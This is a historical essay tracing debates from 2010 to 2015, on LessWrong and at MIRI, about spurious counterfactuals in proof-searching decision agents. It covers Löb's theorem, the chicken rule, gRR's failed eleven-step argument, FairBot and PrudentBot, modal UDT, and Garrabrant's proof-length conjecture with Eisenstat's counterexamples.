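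The system can also prove the moral argument for action 2, that taking it yields 10 and not taking it yields at most 10. This doesn't contradict X. Since the world returns 10 for everything except action 1, X and the world's code together imply that the agent takes action 1, and the agent does take it. The chicken rule would have prevented this choice, because a system that proves X also proves that the agent won't take action 2.

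In August 2010, Slepnev had rejected a similar use of Löb's theorem because PA would have had to assume its own consistency. The new derivation doesn't need this assumption. The agent receives one proof and acts on it without looking for others, so step 2 follows directly from its code.

The same construction works for any action. If Q searches for a moral argument for action a with the utility that a actually yields, the agent takes a. Slepnev concluded that an agent can't rely on a mathematical intuition module just because it returns only valid arguments. The 2010 thread had shown that requiring true statements wasn't enough, and Slepnev's example shows that requiring proofs isn't enough either, because the result also depends on how the agent, or whatever supplies its proofs, chooses among them.

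After a MIRI workshop, Fallenstein (2013) explained in *The 5-and-10 problem and the tiling agents formalism* which other designs have the same weakness. An agent that acts once it has proved that its action achieves a fixed goal, such as a utility of at least 7, avoids the problem because it needs only a statement about the action it actually takes. Realistic agents can still have the problem, even though they usually can't find the best action, much less prove that it is best. Suppose an agent has a default action and switches whenever it proves that another action is better. If the default yields 10, the agent might prove that if it takes the default, it gets 1, and so switch to an action that yields 5. The statement it proved is then true because it doesn't take the default. Fallenstein noted that Slepnev's construction is easy to adapt to this case.

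### Nesov's diagnosis

Nesov traced the failure to two features of the setup. Q accepts only a spurious moral argument and ignores the natural ones, and the agent then acts on what Q finds. So if the spurious argument is provable, it is true. Because this implication is itself provable, Löb's theorem implies that the spurious argument is provable too.

An ordinary search accepts any moral argument it finds. If Q also accepted arguments for action 2, it might first find the natural proof that action 2 is best, so in step 1, X having a proof would no longer guarantee that Q returned it. The system then couldn't derive "if X is provable, then X" simply by following the code, and couldn't apply Löb's theorem this way. Nesov called Q's selectiveness "motivated skepticism". The Löb argument guarantees that Q's search succeeds despite this selectiveness, rather than running forever.

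He also concluded, half-jokingly, that if you take what an "Oracle AI" (an AI that only answers questions) tells you seriously, "it can argue you into doing anything at all". The formal result covers only an agent that commits in advance to acting on any valid moral argument. A person who reads a proof that $5 is the best choice can still look at the world's code and take the $10.

Slepnev wondered whether Q could be made faster, because going through all proofs in order takes exponential time. He had first tried to build the self-referential proof directly, in the style of Henkin's sentence, but had failed. A commenter called gRR suggested joining two proofs, one showing that if Q's output is a valid proof of X, then X is true, and the other showing that Q's output is a valid proof of X. gRR only outlined this, and nobody in the thread completed it.

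A commenter called Dmytry thought the agent shouldn't have its own source code when it reasons about its output. It could instead treat the output as an unknown variable, work out the utility for each value, and choose the best. Slepnev replied that the agent must recognize statements about A to check the proofs it is given, and that this seems to require A's code. Dmytry answered that Newcomb's problem already says that Omega predicts *you*, so the agent doesn't have to find itself in a description of Omega's simulation. That is true of the usual statement of the problem, but it doesn't help when the predictor runs an equivalent program with different code.

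One commenter on orthonormal's post blamed the problem on unlimited computing power, since programs in a real contest have to finish in a fixed number of steps. Orthonormal replied that the first example of a self-fulfilling proof had used a checker that looked only at proofs below a fixed length, so infinite searches weren't the cause.

About five years later, another commenter argued that Slepnev's agent wasn't running UDT. UDT chooses the best of several policies, while this agent can accept an action as best only because its logic has ruled out all the others. Slepnev had called the agent only "UDT-ish". The objection fairly describes what UDT is supposed to do, but in 2012 nobody had a general method for comparing policies without relying on statements like these.

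### The same failure by accident

Q is so contrived that a programmer might dismiss the risk, so Slepnev described how an ordinary-looking design could go wrong in the same way.

Suppose the world runs a long calculation before it returns 10 for action 2. The natural proof that action 2 is best has to follow that calculation, so it becomes much longer. The spurious proof for action 1 stays about the same length because it doesn't depend on what action 2 returns. It shows that the agent takes action 1, which makes any statement of the form "if the agent takes action 2, then..." true.

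An intuition module might save time by starting with the actions that are likely to have short proofs. But it may then look for a proof about action 1 first, as Q does, and the agent may take the 5. Slepnev said only that this *may* happen. He didn't write out such a module or prove that it fails.

He also considered a world that pays 0 at the end of the long calculation. Action 1 is the right choice there, and the agent may take it because of the same spurious proof, without working out what action 2 pays. Someone testing the agent on this world would see it choose correctly and might not notice the flaw.

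### Can an agent that searches by length be fooled?

Orthonormal asked whether the attack could also work on an agent that searches for proofs itself. If the agent lists proofs in order of length and acts on the first moral argument it finds, could someone write a world in which a particular spurious argument comes first? Orthonormal also asked about an agent that tests moral arguments with a halting oracle. Could someone write a world that also uses the oracle, so that only a spurious argument passes the test? Slepnev thought both questions were reasonable but didn't know the answers.

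gRR took up the question about length and wrote a series of malicious worlds. In each one, the world-program searches for proofs about the agent, up to some very large length N, before deciding what to pay. The early versions aim to make the agent find this statement, which I'll call M: "if A() = 1, then U() = 5, and if A() ≠ 1, then U() ≤ 5".

In the first version, the world program returns 5 for action 1 if it finds a proof of M, and it always returns 10 for action 2. gRR believed that M had a proof and that both programs would find it. Slepnev asked why M was provable. Löb's theorem requires a proof of "if M is provable, then M", and this doesn't follow from the code, because the agent might find a different argument earlier and take action 2. gRR had relied on Slepnev's earlier proof about cooperating programs, but those programs search for a proof of only one statement and never stop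 early after proving a different one.

gRR tried to remove the competition. In the next version, if the world finds M first, it pays 5 for action 1 and 0 for anything else. If it first finds an argument that some other action a is best with utility u, it pays u − 1 for a and u + 1 for anything else, so the argument is false. gRR reasoned that a sound system would never prove such an argument, and that M would therefore win if it had a proof shorter than N. Slepnev answered that the agent can't assume its proof system is sound, because that would imply that the system is consistent.

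gRR then argued by cases. Either "if M is provable, then M" is true, or the system is inconsistent and proves everything, including that statement. Slepnev agreed, but in the second case the statement is only *provable*, and gRR needed it to be true in both cases. To close the gap, gRR inferred "M is provable" from "it is provable that M is provable". When Slepnev asked why this followed, gRR replied, "Sorry, my error. Two errors, even." By Löb's theorem, PA can't make this inference in general.

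gRR marked that argument as wrong and also withdrew a variant in which the world paid 0 whenever it found a competing argument first. Slepnev thought the approach lacked a central idea and that rearranging symbols would only invite "more and more subtle mistakes". In such cases, he said, he tried to rethink the whole problem until the answer became obvious.

Another version did make M provable. The world first searched only for a proof of M, and if it found one, it paid 5 for action 1 and 0 for everything else. "If M has a short enough proof, then M" follows from the world's code alone, so Löb's theorem applies. The world therefore finds a proof of M no matter which agent is playing, and never pays 10 for action 2. This makes action 1 the correct choice rather than a mistake, so gRR rejected the version as a solution to orthonormal's problem. By gRR's account, the previous version would have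 had the same fault even if its proof had been valid.

### The eleven-step argument

gRR's last attempt in the thread was more careful. The agent searches PA's proofs in order of length and acts on the first moral argument. The world uses a stronger system, PA with the added axiom "PA is consistent", and searches it up to length N for a proof that the agent takes action 1. If it finds one, it pays 5 for action 1 and 0 for anything else. Otherwise it pays 10 for action 2 and 0 for anything else.

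This addresses both earlier problems. The world's system can use the consistency of PA, but the agent's system can't. The payoffs also depend on which program is playing. A program that always takes action 2 gets 10, so an agent that took action 1 and got 5 would have missed a higher payoff.

gRR's argument uses three statements, which I have relabeled:

- **T:** A() = 1.
- **F:** For some u, if A() = 1, then U() = u, and if A() ≠ 1, then U() < u.
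- **G:** For some action a other than 1 and some u, if A() = a, then U() = u, and if A() ≠ a, then U() ≤ u.

F is supposed to mean that action 1 is best, and G that some other action is. Prov_A means provable in PA. Prov_U means provable in the world's system with a proof shorter than N. gRR claimed that the world's system can prove each of the following:

1. Prov_U(T) → F, from the world's code.
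2. F → not G, from the definitions.
3. Prov_U(T) → not G, from steps 1 and 2.
4. Not G → not Prov_A(G), because PA is consistent.
5. Prov_A(Prov_U(T) → F), because the agent can inspect the world's code too.
6. Prov_A(Prov_U(T)) → Prov_A(F), from step 5.
7. Prov_U(T) → Prov_A(Prov_U(T)), because PA can check any proof the world finds.
8. Prov_U(T) → Prov_A(F) and not Prov_A(G), from steps 3, 4, 6 and 7.
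9. Prov_A(F) and not Prov_A(G) → T, because the agent finds an argument for action 1 and none for any other action.
10. Prov_U(T) → T, from steps 8 and 9.
11. T, by Löb's theorem.

Slepnev didn't notice the comment for some time, and then he asked about step 2. F doesn't imply "not G", although it seems to, since no other action can be best if action 1 is strictly better than all the others. F and G consist of material implications, and u can be any number, so both can be true at once. Slepnev gave the example of a different agent and world where A() = 2 and U() = 0. G is true with a = 2 and u = 0, because the agent takes action 2 and gets 0. F is also true, with u = 1. "If A() = 1, then U() = 1" holds because the agent doesn't take action 1, and "if A() ≠ 1, then U() < 1" holds because 0 is less than 1.

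Slepnev asked whether the step relied on some special feature of gRR's two programs. No such feature can save it, as the same check on the possible results in gRR's world shows:

| Result | F is true with | G is true with |
|---|---|---|
| Slepnev's example: A() = 2, U() = 0 | u = 1 | a = 2, u = 0 |
| The agent is fooled: A() = 1, U() = 5 | u = 5 | a = 2, u = 5 |
| The agent chooses well: A() = 2, U() = 10 | u = 11 | a = 2, u = 10 |

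F and G are both true even when the agent is fooled, as gRR wanted to prove. But they give almost no information about which action is best, because each can be true just by describing an action the agent doesn't take. Step 2 is therefore false, so steps 3, 8, 10 and 11 are unsupported.

gRR didn't reply to Slepnev's question in the thread or mark the argument as withdrawn. The edited version of *Decision Theories* still credits gRR with proving that a game with malicious code can dupe a naive agent whose inference module is good. The eleven steps don't prove this, though the claim could still be true. The thread left both of orthonormal's questions open, and Benson-Tilsen (2014), in *UDT with Known Search Order*, later worked out how search order determines the choice for one class of agents with halting oracles.

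## 2013 to 2014: flaws in the repairs and the move to workshops

In March 2013, more than a year after the chicken rule was introduced, a LessWrong member called Karl posted *A problem with "playing chicken with the universe"*, which described a case where agents that use the rule fail. Under the rule, an agent immediately takes any action that it proves it won't take. Slepnev's agent in *A model of UDT with a halting oracle* looks for such proofs one action at a time, but Slepnev's post didn't specify an order. Karl showed that the order matters, even though the agent never finds such a proof if its proof system is sound.

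### Two agents that differ only in the order of their checks

Two agents, A and A′, play a Prisoner's Dilemma using Slepnev's algorithm, and both search for proofs in PA. They differ only in that A first checks for a proof that it won't defect, while A′ first checks for a proof that it won't cooperate. If one defects and the other cooperates, the defector gets 5 and the cooperator gets 0. Each agent cooperates with an exact copy of itself, but A gives up when it plays A′.

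Karl's proof uses models of PA, which are structures in which all of PA's axioms are true. Whatever PA proves is true in every model. The ordinary natural numbers are one model. Because PA can't prove its own consistency, there is another model, M, in which "PA is inconsistent" is true.

1. In M, every statement counts as provable. Each agent therefore finds a "proof" that it won't take the first action it checks, and takes that action. A defects, A′ cooperates, and the payoffs are 5 and 0.
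2. PA can't prove anything that is false in M. So the only payoff it could prove for A's defecting is 5, and the only payoff it could prove for A′'s cooperating is 0.
3. In reality PA is sound, so neither agent finds a proof in the chicken step. A′ won't choose to cooperate, since the best it could prove about cooperating is that it pays 0.
4. If A found a theorem for each of its actions, it would defect, because 5 is the highest payoff in the game. But it would get 5 only if A′ cooperated, which A′ doesn't do. PA would then have proved something false, so A must be missing a theorem, and it gives up.

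The problem also affects other games. For the first action an agent checks, PA can prove at most one utility, which is whatever the agent would get in M, a model where PA is inconsistent. The agent's real choice therefore depends on what happens in M.

Slepnev replied that his 2011 post had claimed the result only for identical players. He didn't think it was obvious that an agent should cooperate with a slightly modified copy if it couldn't prove that the copy would too. UDT looks for exact copies of the agent in the world, so he considered it essentially a theory for one player. He suspected that the group was missing "some big new insight" about games with several players.

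One reader had forgotten what the chicken rule was for. After someone explained, the reader proposed replacing the rule with a stronger oracle, one that could report the answer a program settles on even if the program revises it many times first. The agent would look through every theorem of the form "if I do a, the utility is at least u", take the action with the highest u, and return an error if there was no highest. A reply argued from Löb's theorem that this agent would always return an error. Suppose PA proves that the agent returns an error. PA then proves that the agent takes no action, and therefore that every action yields at least any utility you like. No utility is highest, so the agent does return an error. PA can prove this implication, so by Löb's theorem it proves that the agent returns an error.

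The reader accepted this and suggested that the agent go through PA's theorems in order and take action a as soon as it found a theorem that it wouldn't take a. That helps two players only if PA can prove that their different search orders lead them to the same action first. According to the reply, no rearrangement could remove the underlying difficulty, because there is always a model in which everything is provable.

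Someone downvoted Karl's post, and one reader found its opening paragraph too confrontational. Karl replied that when he began, it had seemed obvious to him too that the order of the checks didn't matter.

### Robust cooperation

The next month, participants in a MIRI workshop in Berkeley worked on programs that cooperate without being exact copies of each other. The resulting paper, *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014), had a draft dated 31 May 2013, according to a comment on Scott Aaronson's blog post *Three things that I should've gotten around to years ago* (2013).

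Economists had known since the 1980s that a program could safely cooperate with opponents whose source code was identical to its own, but such a program defects against a copy with one irrelevant change. The paper's alternative, FairBot, cooperates if PA proves that its opponent will cooperate with it, and otherwise defects. If PA is sound, no opponent can defect while FairBot cooperates.

When two FairBots play each other, the outcome isn't obvious, because mutual cooperation and mutual defection both look consistent. Let P be "the first FairBot cooperates" and Q be "the second FairBot cooperates".

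1. From the programs' code, PA proves "if P is provable, then Q" and "if Q is provable, then P".
2. If "P and Q" is provable, then P and Q are each provable, so by step 1 both are true.
3. PA can carry out step 2 itself, so it proves "if 'P and Q' is provable, then P and Q".
4. By Löb's theorem, PA proves "P and Q", and both programs cooperate.

Slepnev proved this result, and Barasz and colleagues reproduced his proof from an unpublished draft with his permission. Like his 2010 programs, a FairBot needs only one proof to cooperate, so the argument doesn't require PA to prove its own consistency.

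Karl's two agents fail because of the order of two checks, but FairBots can differ much more than that and still cooperate. They can be written in different programming languages or even use proof systems that contradict each other. For example, a FairBot that searches for proofs in PA plus the axiom "PA is inconsistent" cooperates with one that searches in PA plus "PA is consistent".

FairBot cooperates with a program that always cooperates, when it could defect and get more. PrudentBot fixes this by requiring two proofs before it cooperates. The first, in PA, must show that the opponent cooperates with PrudentBot. The second, in PA+1 (PA plus the axiom that PA is consistent), must show that the opponent defects against DefectBot, a program that always defects.

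| | Against CooperateBot | Against DefectBot | Against FairBot | Against PrudentBot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FairBot | Cooperates | Defects | Cooperates | Cooperates |
| PrudentBot | Defects | Defects | Cooperates | Cooperates |

The second proof needs the stronger system because FairBot defects against DefectBot only when there is no proof that DefectBot cooperates. PA can't prove that no such proof exists, because that would prove its own consistency. If PrudentBot used PA for both proofs, it would no longer cooperate with itself.

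PrudentBot checks how its opponent treats another program. This is an ordinary fact, not a claim about what would happen if PrudentBot acted differently, so the check avoids spurious counterfactuals. The paper also shows that some check of this kind is necessary for "modal agents", whose choices depend only on what is provable about their opponents' behavior. If a modal agent considers only how its opponent treats the agent itself, and PA proves that the agent cooperates with FairBot, then PA also proves that it cooperates with CooperateBot.

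The paper doesn't replace a general decision theory. Barasz and colleagues found no useful definition of the best modal agent, partly because for any given program, someone can write an opponent that punishes it. In games with several good outcomes, versions of FairBot and PrudentBot leave the players with a bargaining problem, as in Slepnev's earlier example of two programs dividing $10. Barasz and colleagues also thought exchanging source code was too artificial for the results to apply directly to people or governments.

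*Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) extends the result to programs with limited proof searches, and *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) derives it again for FairBot. *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (2022) mentions that a version of the original paper, with the authors in a different order, appeared at an AAAI-14 workshop.

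### Who found the errors now

The acknowledgments in *Robust Cooperation* name many people from the LessWrong threads. The authors thanked Dai, Drescher, Nesov and Slepnev for comments on drafts and partial results, and separately thanked LessWrong readers for comments on a preprint. They also cited Drescher's book among the work that inspired them. The acknowledgments don't record which errors anyone found, so it's hard to tell how much the readers changed. Two of the authors also wrote a program that verified the results.

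LessWrong readers had checked Slepnev's 2010 proofs in public. With *Robust Cooperation*, much of the work happened in person before they saw a preprint.

Yudkowsky described the same process in his account of another 2013 result, on probabilistic logic. Paul Christiano had an idea for a system that could assign probabilities to statements about its own probabilities without contradicting itself. Christiano, Yudkowsky, Marcello Herreshoff and Mihaly Barasz spent a week at a MIRI workshop proving that one version after another wouldn't work, before finding one that seemed to. These failed versions didn't leave a public thread, whereas a sequence of failed versions like gRR's malicious worlds in 2012 stayed in the LessWrong comments, where anyone could see who had refuted what.

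Commenters still corrected posts in public. In February 2014 Slepnev, still posting as cousin_it, published *Single player extensive-form games as a model of UDT* (cousin_it, 2014). The highest-rated comment, by Scott Garrabrant, began "You are ignoring an important detail". Only four people, including Slepnev, wrote the thread's 26 comments.

Commenters on the forum also used ideas from the workshops. In a discussion of "Agent simulates predictor", a problem in which an agent loses money because it can work out the predictor's forecast, one commenter suggested making the predictor work like FairBot. It would fill the opaque box only if it found a proof, within some fixed length, that the agent would take that box alone. Someone replied that the agent would probably still take both boxes.

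### An agent that knows its own search order

Slepnev had warned in 2012 that an agent might choose badly just because its proof search went through actions in an unlucky order. In an August 2014 MIRI report, Benson-Tilsen worked out exactly when this happens for one kind of agent.

The agent has a finite list of actions and no chicken rule. For each action, it goes through the possible utilities in a fixed order and asks a halting oracle whether PA proves that the action yields that utility. It records the first utility for which the answer is yes. It then takes the action with the highest recorded utility, breaking ties in favor of the highest-numbered action.

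The theorem assumes that PA is sound, that the payoff depends only on which action the agent takes, and that PA can prove the true payoff of every action. The agent's code contains its search order, so PA can also prove statements about that order.

The utility the agent records for an action is either the true one or the first one it asks about. The true one is provable, so the search always stops there or earlier. If it stops earlier, PA proves two different utilities for the action, and therefore proves that the agent won't take it. PA can then prove any utility for that action, including the first one the agent asks about, so the search must have stopped there.

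Now suppose the agent can take $5 or $10. The first payoff it checks is 5 for the $5 and 0 for the $10. If PA proved that the agent won't take the $10, the agent would record those two payoffs and take the $5. So if "the agent won't take the $10" is provable, it is true. This argument can be formalized in PA, so by Löb's theorem PA proves that the agent won't take the $10. The agent therefore takes the $5, even though nobody has planted a misleading proof.

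In the general theorem, action *a* dominates action *b* if *a*'s true utility and the first utility the agent checks for *a* are both higher than the first utility it checks for *b*. An action is safe if it dominates every better action and no worse action dominates it. Benson-Tilsen proved that exactly one action is safe and that the agent takes it.

For any two actions, if the worse one dominates the better one, the better one is unsafe; otherwise, the worse one is unsafe. So at most one action can be safe. The remaining step is to show that the agent never takes an unsafe action. Suppose it takes *a*. PA is sound, so the agent has recorded *a*'s true utility.

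1. Suppose a worse action *b* dominates *a*. If PA proved that the agent won't take *a*, the agent would record the first utility it checks for *a*. Whatever it recorded for *b* would be higher, so it wouldn't take *a*. By Löb's theorem, PA proves that the agent won't take *a*, which is false.
2. Suppose *a* fails to dominate a better action *b*. The agent can't have recorded *b*'s true utility, or it would have taken *b*. So it recorded the first one it checked, which must be lower than *a*'s true utility. Since *a* doesn't dominate *b*, the first utility checked for *a* must be lower still. If PA proved that the agent won't take *a*, the agent would record that lower number and prefer *b*. Löb's theorem again gives a false proof.

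For the $5 and $10, the theorem gives the following results, if the $10 has the higher number in a tie:

| First utility checked for the $5 | First utility checked for the $10 | Agent takes |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0 | $5 |
| 0 | 1 | $10 |
| 10 | 7 | $10 |
| 10 | 10 | $10 |

In the second row, the agent chooses correctly but records a spurious utility of 0 for the $5, the kind of hidden flaw Slepnev had warned about.

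The report concludes that "playing chicken" is the only way to guarantee the best result. If the designer knows which actions and utilities are possible but not which go together, the agent should first check whether each action yields the highest possible utility, or infinity. Any action that PA proved the agent wouldn't take would pass this check, so the agent would take one of these actions, which is impossible if PA is sound. The check therefore has the same effect as the chicken rule.

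The word "only" isn't quite right. If there are two actions and the only possible utilities are 5 and 10, an agent that starts with 10 for action 1 and 5 for action 2 also always gets the best result available, because action 2 wins ties. The proof doesn't cover such cases because it assumes that the neglected action could always be worth still more.

Benson-Tilsen's report doesn't settle the two questions orthonormal raised in 2012. The first was whether a world could be designed to fool an agent that searches proofs in order of length. Benson-Tilsen's agent orders possible utilities instead, and the length of a proof makes no difference to an oracle. The second was about a world that itself uses an oracle to ensure that only a misleading argument passes the agent's test. The report's setting rules out such a world because the true payoffs are always provable. The theorem does show that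 an agent with an oracle can choose badly in a simple world that wasn't designed to fool it.

Benson-Tilsen still found the chicken rule unsatisfying, because the agent sabotages its self-knowledge. It was also unclear whether an agent able to edit its own code would keep the rule. The rule is also harder to use with probabilities. An agent could immediately take any action it assigns probability zero, but in the probabilistic logic from the MIRI workshop, this might raise the action's probability only to an infinitesimal.

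### Spurious counterfactuals for an academic audience

Two papers by Nate Soares and Benja Fallenstein introduced the problem to readers who hadn't followed LessWrong. *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2015) began as a MIRI technical report in 2014 and is the extended version of a paper accepted to the AGI-2015 conference. *Two Attempts to Formalize Counterpossible Reasoning in Deterministic Settings* is shorter and uses the philosophical term "counterpossible" for a counterfactual whose condition is logically impossible. Some counterpossibles seem sensible. For example, we can imagine how internet encryption would fail if P equaled NP, that is, if every problem whose solutions are easy to check were also easy to solve. This would still make sense even if someone proved that P doesn't equal NP.

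Both papers start with the standard theories and their failures, then introduce proof search. Their version of UDT goes through the possible outcomes from best to worst. For each outcome, it checks whether PA proves that some action leads to it, and returns the first such action it finds. In a Prisoner's Dilemma against an identical agent, the outcomes are 3, 2, 1 and 0. The algorithm finds no proof that either action leads to 3, then finds a proof that cooperating leads to 2, and cooperates.

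The papers also apply this algorithm to a program that isn't running it. The available actions are High, Med and Low, worth 3, 2 and 1, but the program, `const Low`, always returns Low. Suppose we use the algorithm to find the best action for this program, and it checks Med before High. PA proves that the program doesn't return Med, so PA also proves "if the program returns Med, the outcome is 3". The algorithm therefore recommends Med, although High is better.

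An agent that uses the algorithm to make its own choice avoids this mistake because the algorithm checks the best outcome first, which is the search order the 2014 report recommends. The papers credit Benson-Tilsen for the argument.

Slepnev had warned in 2010 that his approach would fail if one agent reasoned about another, and `const Low` is a very simple example. Soares and Fallenstein took the example as a reason to doubt that logical implication was the right basis for counterfactuals. They asked how complex a program has to be to count as an agent, and whether a rock with "Low" written on it would qualify.

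The two papers leave out most of the history. *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* cites Dai's 2009 post for UDT, but cites Slepnev only for a version of the $10 bargaining game. The shorter paper cites Dai and Yudkowsky but not Slepnev. Neither mentions the August 2010 thread where readers worked through the proof-searching agent. An academic reader could follow the citations to Benson-Tilsen, who credited Slepnev with the model and Nesov with the chicken rule but did not credit the readers whose objections had led to them.

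## 2015 to 2026: the same problems on later forums

By 2015 much of the formal work had moved from LessWrong to the Intelligent Agent Foundations Forum, which MIRI ran for technical research. Its posts are now archived on the Alignment Forum. The contributors were few and often knew each other from MIRI workshops, and even a post that started a long line of work might get only six comments. They still looked for errors in their own and each other's arguments.

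### Modal UDT

Much of the forum's early work concerned modal UDT, a version of the proof-searching agent written in provability logic, which uses the symbol □ for "PA proves that". A writer can describe both the agent and its world in a few short formulas and work out exactly what the agent will do, sometimes with a computer program. One forum member recommended such models because a reader can see when a result depends on an unstated assumption.

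Modal UDT numbers the possible outcomes from best to worst and the actions in a fixed order. It then works as follows:

1. For the best outcome, it checks each action in turn for a proof that the action leads to that outcome. It takes the first action that has one.
2. If no action has such a proof, it does the same for the next-best outcome, and so on down the list.
3. If it gets to the end without finding a proof, it takes a default action.

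Benja Fallenstein had proved that this agent does as well as possible on any problem where the outcome provably depends only on the agent's action, as long as the agent's proof system is strong enough.

One post said that agents of this kind could not prove any spurious counterfactuals, and left the proof as an easy exercise. A commenter pointed out that an agent that checks the $10 before the $5 may be able to prove that it will take the $10. It can then prove anything about taking the $5, including that it yields the better outcome. This does no harm, because the agent takes the $10 anyway. The commenter corrected the claim to say that the agent either gets the best possible outcome or finds no spurious counterfactuals. The replies accepted this, and one noted that only the "malignant" spurious counterfactuals need to be ruled out.

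### Fallenstein's five-and-ten variant

Fallenstein also found a problem that modal UDT gets wrong. The agent chooses between two actions. Action 1 gives the best of three outcomes, unless PA proves that the agent won't take action 1, in which case it gives the worst. Action 2 always gives the middle one.

Action 1 looks like the right choice. PA is sound, so if the agent takes action 1, PA has no proof that it won't. A program that takes action 1 without reasoning gets the best outcome, but modal UDT takes action 2. To show why, let C be the statement "if the agent takes action 1, then PA proves that it doesn't take action 1".

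1. Suppose PA proves C. From C and the rules of this world, PA can also prove that action 1 gives the worst outcome.
2. Suppose the agent takes action 1. PA easily proves that action 2 gives the middle outcome, so the agent's search would have stopped there at the latest. It must therefore have found a proof that action 1 gives the best or the middle outcome.
3. PA now proves two different outcomes for action 1. Since only one outcome can happen, PA proves that the agent doesn't take action 1.
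4. So if PA proves C, then C is true. PA can follow this reasoning itself, and by Löb's theorem it proves C.

PA therefore proves that action 1 gives the worst outcome, and the agent settles for the middle one.

The fault comes from the chicken rule, under which an agent takes any action it proves it won't take. Modal UDT has no separate step for this rule, but its search order has the same effect. As Karl had done in 2013, Fallenstein looked at models of PA, including the strange ones in which PA counts as inconsistent. The agent in effect judges action 1 by all the models in which it takes action 1. In every one, it takes that action only because the model contains a "proof" that it won't. The chicken rule guarantees that such models exist, but they are a poor guide to what action 1 is worth, because this decision problem gives a bad payoff in exactly that situation.

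Fallenstein considered the objection that failing one contrived problem proves little, because for any agent, someone can write an "evil" problem that punishes whatever that agent does and rewards everything else. Fallenstein replied that the agent misjudges its options in the new problem but not in an evil problem, which would still punish the agent if it had acted differently.

Fallenstein had suggested testing whether the agent's counterfactuals can be trusted by checking that PA proves exactly one outcome for each action. A problem that rewards action 1 if PA is consistent and action 2 otherwise fails this test. PA can't prove what either action leads to, so nobody should expect an agent that relies on PA to do well. The new problem passes the test, even though the outcome PA proves for action 1 is wrong, so the test doesn't warn the agent. The proof covers only agents that search in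 PA, but Fallenstein noted that one could build a similar problem for a stronger system.

### Garrabrant's conjecture on proof length

At a MIRI workshop in May 2015, Scott Garrabrant suggested a way to separate good counterfactuals from spurious ones. If the shortest proof of "if P, then Q" is much shorter than the shortest proof of "if P, then not Q", then Q is what would happen if P were true. The idea is that a spurious proof is usually longer because it has to show that P is false and then derive Q from the falsehood.

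Most people at the workshop expected the conjecture to be wrong but couldn't find a good counterexample, and they started calling it the "Trolljecture". Garrabrant posted it on 15 May. He left undefined what makes a counterfactual legitimate, how much shorter "much shorter" is, and which proof system measures the lengths, because he didn't want anyone to refute the idea with an artificial choice of system. Slepnev had raised that difficulty in December 2011, when a LessWrong reader suggested comparing proof lengths.

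Sam Eisenstat answered in the comments with a counterexample found the day before. Fallenstein questioned one step, which seemed to need PA to be sound, not just consistent. Misha had corrected Slepnev's 2011 post on the same distinction. Here, however, consistency was enough, because the step concerned the first action that Eisenstat's agent checks when it applies the chicken rule. Eisenstat agreed that the original comment had skipped too much and noticed a second place that needed the same argument. Fallenstein pointed out that the earlier five-and-ten variant was also a counterexample.

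Eisenstat followed this with a simpler version in *A Counterexample to an Informal Conjecture on Proof Length and Logical Counterfactuals*. Here A is the agent and U is the world:

```
def U():
    if A() == 1:
        return 10 if PA is consistent else 0
    return 5

def A():
    if PA proves "if A() = 1, then U() = 10":
        return 1
    return 2
```

| | PA is consistent | PA is inconsistent |
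|---|---|---|
| Action 1 | 10 | 0 |
| Action 2 | 5 | 5 |

PA is consistent, so action 1 would pay 10. But PA proves that it pays 0. The argument, slightly shortened, runs inside PA:

1. Suppose the agent takes action 1. By its code, it found a proof that action 1 pays 10.
2. PA can check that this proof exists, so PA also proves that the agent takes action 1.
3. Putting these together, PA proves that the world pays 10 for action 1, and therefore proves that PA is consistent.
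4. By Gödel's second theorem, a system that proves its own consistency is inconsistent. So PA is inconsistent, and the world pays 0.

PA cannot prove that action 1 yields something other than 0, because in a model where PA counts as inconsistent, the agent's search succeeds automatically, and it takes action 1 and gets 0. So the statement that action 1 yields 0, which looks false, has a proof of some definite length, and its opposite has none. By Garrabrant's conjecture, if the agent took action 1, it would get 0 and PA would be inconsistent.

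Eisenstat also covered the possibility that the conjecture may have been meant only for pairs of statements that both have proofs. He limited the agent's search to proofs of length n. The argument for 0 still works, and the length of its proof grows only with the logarithm of n. PA can now also prove that action 1 yields 10, with a proof that traces the agent's whole run and shows that it doesn't take action 1. This proof must be longer than n, because otherwise the agent would have found it and taken action 1.

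Eisenstat located the fault in step 1, which reasons from the action back to the search that caused it. This is logically valid but "causally backwards". Yudkowsky's 2009 surgery blocked the same kind of inference by cutting the decision off from its causes, but it needed a causal diagram, and nobody had one for mathematical statements.

Some participants wondered whether the counterfactual was wrong. Someone reasoning in PA doesn't know that PA is consistent, so perhaps 0 is a fair answer from that state of knowledge. Eisenstat wasn't convinced, because that ignorance should leave the reasoner unsure what action 1 pays, whereas PA proves that it pays 0. Another commenter imagined the agent reasoning that its free choice would *cause* arithmetic to be inconsistent, but mostly didn't believe this defense either.

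### A second conjecture fails

Patrick LaVictoire, who wrote MIRI's primer on Löb's theorem, tried to save the idea in *Proof Length and Logical Counterfactuals Revisited*, after discussions with Jonathan Lee and Holger Dell at a later workshop. His version gives a statement a score between 0 and 1 by dividing the length of the shortest proof of its negation by the combined length of the shortest proofs of the statement and its negation. If the statement takes 100 lines to prove and its negation takes 900, the score is 0.9.

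A consistent system never proves two contradictory statements, so LaVictoire deliberately used premises that contradict each other. In Eisenstat's example, the premises are that PA is consistent and that the agent takes action 1. From these, a proof that the payoff is 10 takes only a few lines, because it follows directly from the world's code. A proof that the payoff is 0 is much longer because it has to go through Gödel's second theorem, so a payoff of 10 correctly gets a score close to 1.

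LaVictoire said he wasn't very confident in the new conjecture and hoped that any counterexample would be instructive. Eisenstat found one, and LaVictoire noted at the top of the post that this version had failed too. Eisenstat later said the counterexample wasn't deep, because it is easy to write statements that are hard to evaluate. One reader at first thought the conjecture had given a reasonable answer in the new case, but noticed in a follow-up comment that the answer again relied on reasoning backwards from the action.

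If the trouble is backward reasoning, one remedy would be to order all mathematical statements so that a choice can affect only the statements after it. Eisenstat was pessimistic about this because it seemed absurd that there should be a fact about whether 417 × 596 = 248,532 comes before or after 251 × 622 = 156,122. One can always put the agent's decision first and everything else later, but then whatever follows logically from the decision counts as its effect, which brings back the original mistake. According to an earlier post, *Optimal and Causal Counterfactual Worlds*, no such order is possible if there are two statements that are each a counterfactual consequence of the other but don't describe the same world. The post left open whether such a pair exists.

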